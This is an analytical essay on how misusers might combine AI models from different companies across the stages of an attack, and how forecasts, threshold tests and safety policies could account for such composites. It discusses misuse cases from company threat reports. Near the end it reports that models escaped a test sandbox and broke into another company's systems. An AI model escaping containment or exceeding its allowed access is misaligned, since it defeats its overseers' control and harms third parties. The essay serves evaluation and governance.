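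A misuser could give the checking to a strong model and the rest of the work to weaker ones. *Dr. MAS* (2026) tried this on search tasks, and the team performed almost as well as one made up entirely of the stronger model at 41.8% lower cost, so mixing models saved money but didn't add ability. The researchers had also trained the agents to work together, which an ordinary customer of several AI companies can't do.

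### Adapting tools and getting access

Prompts and tools seem to be the smallest obstacle. Ganz and colleagues had to translate each attempt's history into the format each provider's tools expected, but software can do this automatically. SWE-bench's agent used a single basic tool and the same prompts for every model, so switching took almost no extra work. Products now offer this as a feature too. Nous Research's *Mixture of Agents* describes a setting in which an agent consults several models and another model uses their answers to decide what to do. The consulted models see the conversation's text but not the record of the agent's tool use, so even a convenient setting can leave out context.

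Mixing models can still cost more. Companies often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, but XBOW points out that an agent using two models has to store the conversation twice to get this discount.

Getting access to models, especially the strongest ones, is a larger obstacle. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), none of the misuse involved its Fable or Mythos models. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time, but it did steal access to several companies' ordinary commercial models from one AI business.

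A misuser combining models would therefore have lacked Mythos Preview, which led at several stages of the cyber tests. But Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected, and theft or a new release could quickly change which models misusers can use.

Buyers on illegal markets may not know which model they have. Anthropic describes a group that claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but sent customers' requests to a different model. Google reported in February 2026 that a criminal service advertised as an independent model relied on commercial ones. A customer of either service could think they were combining two models while using only one, or choose a model for a strength that the substitute lacked.

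### What do threat reports show?

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that the company was increasingly finding malicious actors who seemed to use several models, and gave three examples:

- A propaganda operation, probably from Russia, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models.
- A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for fraudulent emails and malicious software, and asked it about automating more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not confirm whether they did so, or which model they finally used.
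- OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had already closed.

The third actor may have changed models only because it lost its accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) again said that such actors may use different models at different points in their work, and cited a Chinese influence operator as an example.

Later reports describe misusers combining models more closely. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says a group linked to China pooled accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. Pooling shares costs and makes it easier to keep working when a company closes an account, so it isn't evidence that the group chose each model for a particular stage of its work.

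Anthropic reports that a lone political hacker had agents check findings from different AI models. The hacker broke into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations. Of these cases, this one is the closest to a composite, but it doesn't show how many organisations the hacker would have broken into with Claude alone.

In another of Anthropic's cases, a propagandist in Bangladesh used Claude to write false news stories and 1,500 descriptions of images. Claude could not generate images at all, so Anthropic thinks the descriptions probably went to other models. But some other companies offer both writing and image generation, so the case doesn't show that the operation needed a combination of models.

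Each company behind these reports sees mainly what happens on its own service, and Anthropic says it chose its cases for being notable, not typical. The reports seldom establish whether an actor changed models because of ability, price, refusals or closed accounts, and none compares the result with what one model would have achieved. OpenAI found no evidence in its 2025 cases that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. None of the reports describes a clear composite attack, but this is only weak reassurance, because no single company would be well placed to see one.

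Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) showed experimentally in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that testing models one at a time can miss ways to misuse them together.

### Which costs are falling?

Shared gateways give a user access to several companies' models through one connection, which reduces the work of managing accounts and adapting tools. Anthropic describes one group whose lead agent split work among many others and whose saved records let each session continue from the last. That group's agents seem to have run mainly on Claude, but similar records could make it easier to hand work to another company's model.

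Neither development makes it much easier to judge whether the work is right. According to Anthropic, criminals who use AI to break into networks often don't understand the systems they are attacking and leave the details to the model. A coordinating agent could check each result for them, but it would need to be good at recognising errors in work it might not be able to do itself.

In some stages, as in XBOW's challenges, a misuser can tell whether an attempt worked, so they can try another model when the first one gets stuck. It is harder to verify that an intrusion has gone unnoticed, and a mistake may become apparent only several stages later.

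Biology has fewer quick checks than cyberattacks and more physical work, and a gateway can't supply the judgement and laboratory skills that many people in the novice trials lacked. Handoffs are therefore likely to become easy first in cyberattacks, at stages where software can confirm success within minutes.

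## How should forecasts and threshold tests use the composite?

A forecast of when AI will cross a danger threshold is more informative if it gives three dates: one for the best single model, one for the composite with handoff losses, and one for the composite without them. In their published safety policies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic set thresholds for their own models but not for combinations of models from different companies. A composite threshold could help detect some dangers earlier, but it works better as a prompt for further testing than as a rule for blocking releases.

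### A procedure

1. Fix the stages before testing, because an analyst who picks them after seeing the scores can push the composite upwards by splitting them. Stages that nobody can test stay on the list, labelled as untested.
2. List the models that a misuser could get at each date.
3. Test every model at every stage, with the same number of attempts, the same budget and the same effort to find a good setup.
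4. Choose the best model for each stage on one set of tasks and score it on another, to remove selection bias. Treat the best single model in the same way.
5. Recalculate the composite for a range of handoff losses, and record the date on which each version crosses the threshold.

The list of models depends on how companies release them. Anterola and colleagues account for access by multiplying expected harm by 1 for a public model and by less than 1 for a restricted one. The multiplier may exceed 1 for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, because users can copy it and remove its safeguards. A composite needs all of its models, so the least accessible one limits who can assemble it.

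Equal effort is probably the hardest requirement to meet. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that only seven of twelve company policies covered capability elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance in a test. Companies that do this can still fall short. Anthropic found in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, according to its published update history (Anthropic, 2026). A composite built from companies' own scores would partly measure how much effort each company put into elicitation.

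### Five models and three dates

Suppose an attack has three stages, the threshold is a 50% chance of completing all of them, and five models come out over a year. The table gives the models' success rates after the correction for selection bias.

| Model | Released | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Whole chain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | January | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 29% |
| R | March | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 38% |
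| S | June | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 9% |
| T | September | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 43% |
| U | December | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 60% |

The next table shows the best result available after each release. As before, *h* is the share of the chance of success that remains after each handoff. The values 0.8 and 0.95 roughly span the estimates from coding tests.

| | Jan | Mar | Jun | Sep | Dec | Crosses 50% |
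|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 29% | 38% | 38% | 43% | 60% | December |
| Composite, *h* = 0.8 | 29% | 38% | 40% | 52% | 60% | September |
| Composite, *h* = 0.95 | 29% | 44% | 55% | 62% | 66% | June |
| Frictionless composite | 29% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 70% | June |

The lead time is six months if *h* is above about 0.90, three months if it is between 0.77 and 0.90, and zero if it is below 0.77. The best plan also depends on *h*. In September, with an *h* of 0.8, the best plan is for Model T to do the first two stages and Model S the third, because the loss from an extra handoff would outweigh the gain from using Model R for stage 2.

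Small errors can move these dates. If luck had inflated the winning score at each stage by three points and the analyst had not corrected for it, the frictionless composite would have appeared to cross the threshold in March, at 52%. Even after correction, using 100 scoring tasks per stage leaves a margin of error of about seven points on the September figure of 52%, so a forecast should give that date as "September to December".

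Predicting the dates in advance is harder still. A forecaster in March who assumed, as in the earlier examples, that log-odds rise by 1 a year at every stage would have predicted that the frictionless composite would take about six weeks to cross the threshold and the best single model about five months. They actually took three months and nine months. Capabilities rise in jumps as new models arrive, and a specialist like Model S can raise the composite by 15 points in a day while leaving the single-model frontier unchanged.

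### Why real misuse could fall outside the three dates

The dates are for a tested chain, and real misuse could come later than all of them. In one of the biological trials, novices with several models often did worse than models working alone, so an unskilled user may do much worse than a single well-tested model. An untested stage could also block the chain. If the example had a fourth stage at which every model succeeded 60% of the time, even the frictionless composite would reach only 42% in December.

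Misuse could also come earlier, because people bring their own skills. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's expertise and resources to a partly built ladder, to which AI adds some of the missing rungs. In the example, someone who could complete stage 3 unaided 95% of the time would need only Model R for the other stages. With no handoff loss, that person would have a 52% chance of success in March, three months before the frictionless composite crosses the threshold.

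The models may also be able to do more than the frictionless composite shows. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a single round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, since better tools and techniques may come later.

A forecast should therefore specify the type of attacker it covers. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model. The procedure would produce a different set of dates for each.

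### Do company policies cover combinations?

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its critical levels as the minimum capabilities "a model must possess" to cause severe harm. OpenAI's framework, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, also describes what "the model" can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to "AI systems" with certain abilities, which could include a combination of models, but the company applies the policy to its own models.

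The three companies also compare their models with different baselines, and other companies' models enter the comparison in different ways.

| Company | Baseline | How other companies' models count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For biology, the tools available in 2021. None stated for cyberattacks | Through "marginal risk", according to Anterola and colleagues |
| Google DeepMind | A world without generative AI | A similar public model with weaker safeguards lowers the estimate of added risk |
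| Anthropic | For novel biological and chemical weapons, the best AI models of 2023 | Anthropic may argue that its models add little risk, but must then compare them with competitors' models |

Where these policies count a rival's model, they mostly treat it as a substitute. If a dangerous ability is already public, another model with the same ability adds little. But a rival's model can also be a complement, making a new model more dangerous by doing the stages the new one can't. A test with a 2021 or 2023 baseline doesn't measure this danger, because it compares the new model with old tools and leaves out every other current model. CSIS asks what risk a model adds to "the tools an actor already possesses", which is a better question for this purpose because those tools now include other companies' models.

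Some passages come closer to covering combinations. Google DeepMind tries to assess the systems that people are likely to build with its model, which could include a competitor's model. It also expects any acceleration of AI research to come more from "systems of models integrated with workflows" than from one model. It therefore sees a reason for less strict security, because stealing a single model would matter less.

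Anthropic goes furthest in looking beyond individual models. Every three to six months it publishes a report on the risks of all its publicly deployed models, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers one type of threat at a time. In November the company declared that the threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress had been crossed, without attributing the crossing to any released model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing that bases the decision on expected future models and "our overall rate of progress". A day before the filing, Anthropic had stated, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The decision is a precedent for thresholds that don't depend on one model, but it was based on progress inside one company and didn't combine any models' stage scores.

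These policies also matter legally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires such a framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. But a company whose framework makes no commitments about combinations of models can hardly violate it by ignoring them.

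The laws' definition of harm may be broader than the companies' tests. According to Anterola and colleagues, California and New York define catastrophic risk as materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A model that carried out one indispensable stage of an attack might well have contributed materially, though it's unclear how large the contribution must be. One of OpenAI's cyber tiers similarly covers a model that removes "existing bottlenecks" to scaling up attacks, which could include a specialized model that couldn't carry out an attack alone.

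OpenAI's approach may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its *Preparedness Framework*.

### The model that completes the chain

Model S would pass almost any single-model test in the example. It completes the whole chain 9% of the time, less often than models that had been public for months, yet its release takes the frictionless composite past the threshold. An evaluator can detect this by calculating the model's marginal contribution, where *C* is the composite's success rate:

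marginal contribution of *m* = *C*(all available models) − *C*(all available models except *m*)

In June, the frictionless composite has a 61% chance of completing the chain with Model S and a 46% chance without it, so Model S's marginal contribution is 15 percentage points. Model T is almost five times as likely as Model S to complete the chain alone, but it adds only eight points in September because the composite was already good at the stages where T is strongest.

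Handoff losses can reverse that order:

| | Whole chain alone | Added at release, no handoff loss | Added, *h* = 0.95 | Added, *h* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model S | 9% | 15 points | 11 points | 2 points |
| Model T | 43% | 8 points | 7 points | 12 points |

With an *h* of 0.8, Model S is nearly harmless when it comes out. It becomes useful in September, when Model T can do both other stages and the plan needs only one handoff. An evaluator who had cleared Model S in June would need to test it again, even though the model hadn't changed.

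Marginal contributions are a poor guide to blame. In June, removing any one of Q, R or S would bring the frictionless composite below 50%, so the newest model is no more necessary than the other two. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint result, averages what each model adds over every order in which the models could have arrived. It assigns 28 of the 61 points to R, 20 to Q and 13 to S. That may be a fairer way to divide responsibility, but a company deciding whether to release Model S needs to know what the release would add to the models already available.

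Measuring each model's marginal contribution leaves a loophole for copies. If two companies each had a model identical to S on the market, each model's marginal contribution would be zero, because removing one would leave the other. Both companies could truthfully say that their model made no difference, but if both withdrew, the composite would fall below the threshold. Policies that judge risk relative to competitors have the same weakness. Stelling and colleagues found this approach in several of the twelve frameworks they reviewed and warned that it could let standards slip across the industry. Evaluators can limit the problem by publishing the composite alongside each model's contribution and by treating near-identical models as a group.

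The calculation also requires stage scores for every company's models, ideally including those about to be released. A government institute that tests models from several companies could do this calculation more easily than any developer.

### Should there be composite thresholds?

A composite is relevant to a threshold because thresholds are about what has become feasible. But it is weaker evidence than a single model's result, since nobody has built the system it describes. When one model completes a simulated attack, testers have seen the whole chain work. A composite is a calculation based on assumptions about handoffs and stages, and those assumptions may be wrong.

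Adding a model can only raise the composite or leave it unchanged. Critics can also object to this, but the same is true of the single-model frontier, since a new release can't make the best existing model worse. Once the analyst has removed selection bias, a redundant model raises neither.

The risk of constant alarms is more serious. The frictionless composite crosses 50% in June and stays above it, so a simple alarm would go off for every later release, including Model U, which adds less than two points. A better rule would flag a release only if the composite is above the threshold and the new model adds at least ten points. That rule flags only Model S if there are no handoff losses, and only Model T if *h* is 0.8. In practice the rule would need adjustment, because real attacks can take many forms and each would need its own chain.

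Composite thresholds would also make a company's obligations depend on what its rivals release. An acceptable model could exceed the limit the next day because someone else released a complementary one. Companies might rush to release first, since Model S would have added only nine points if no other model had been on the market. These are good reasons not to make the composite a legal condition for release.

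A simpler way to get earlier warning is to set a lower alarm for single models. Google DeepMind already uses "alert thresholds", which flag that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. In the example, a single-model alarm at 40% would go off in September and one at 35% in March. But Model S would trigger neither alarm. A company also needs some idea of how far the composite is ahead of single models to decide how much to lower the alarm.

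The best argument for composite thresholds is that single-model tests can warn too late or miss a dangerous combination, as Jones and colleagues found. In the example, a government that waits for Model U loses three to six months, unless handoffs are very poor. Existing precautions may give much less notice. The first warning about Astra's critical cyber capabilities came only 25 days before OpenAI confirmed them. Late warnings are especially harmful with open weights, because a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

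On balance, a composite crossing should trigger an alert rather than an automatic ban. Evaluators could respond by checking the stage scores, testing the most worrying combination directly, and asking the companies involved to strengthen their safeguards at the relevant stages. A false alarm would then use up some testing time, but missing a real crossing could mean losing months of preparation.

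### Testing assembled systems directly

Testers could give a skilled team several models and a simulated target and see how far the team gets, instead of multiplying stage scores. This would include real handoffs and any stages the analyst had left out.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) makes a general case for tests of this kind. It favours a few long, messy, real tasks, in which people closely study what the AI did and help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test. In its first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded after one avoidable human intervention. The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had approved it. A score for coding alone would not have shown that an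 agent could get through the forms and the review.

The experiment used one agent, so it doesn't show how well a combination would work. Kapoor and colleagues note that results can vary more between runs than between agents, so a handful of runs can't rank the agents. If a combination succeeds 60% of the time and a single model 43% of the time, testers would need about 135 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $1,000 a run, that would cost $270,000.

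Testers can't try every combination either, since even the small example here allows 125 assignments. They can use stage scores to pick the few worth assembling, then test those to measure the handoff loss instead of assuming it. If the Q, R and S combination succeeded in 45% of runs, compared with the 61% expected without handoff losses, *h* would be about 0.86. The composite in the example would then cross the threshold in September instead of June.

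One success by an assembled system would show that the combination can work, but not how reliably. A failure would show less, because a different team or setup might have succeeded. Testers would also need to give the best single model the same test for comparison.

Testing attacks directly is risky. CSIS reports that OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A test with several companies' models would need at least as much containment, and permission from every provider. Testers should also be careful about what they publish. Crossing dates and overall success rates are useful to governments and forecasters, but a public table of the best model for each stage would help attackers choose which models to use.
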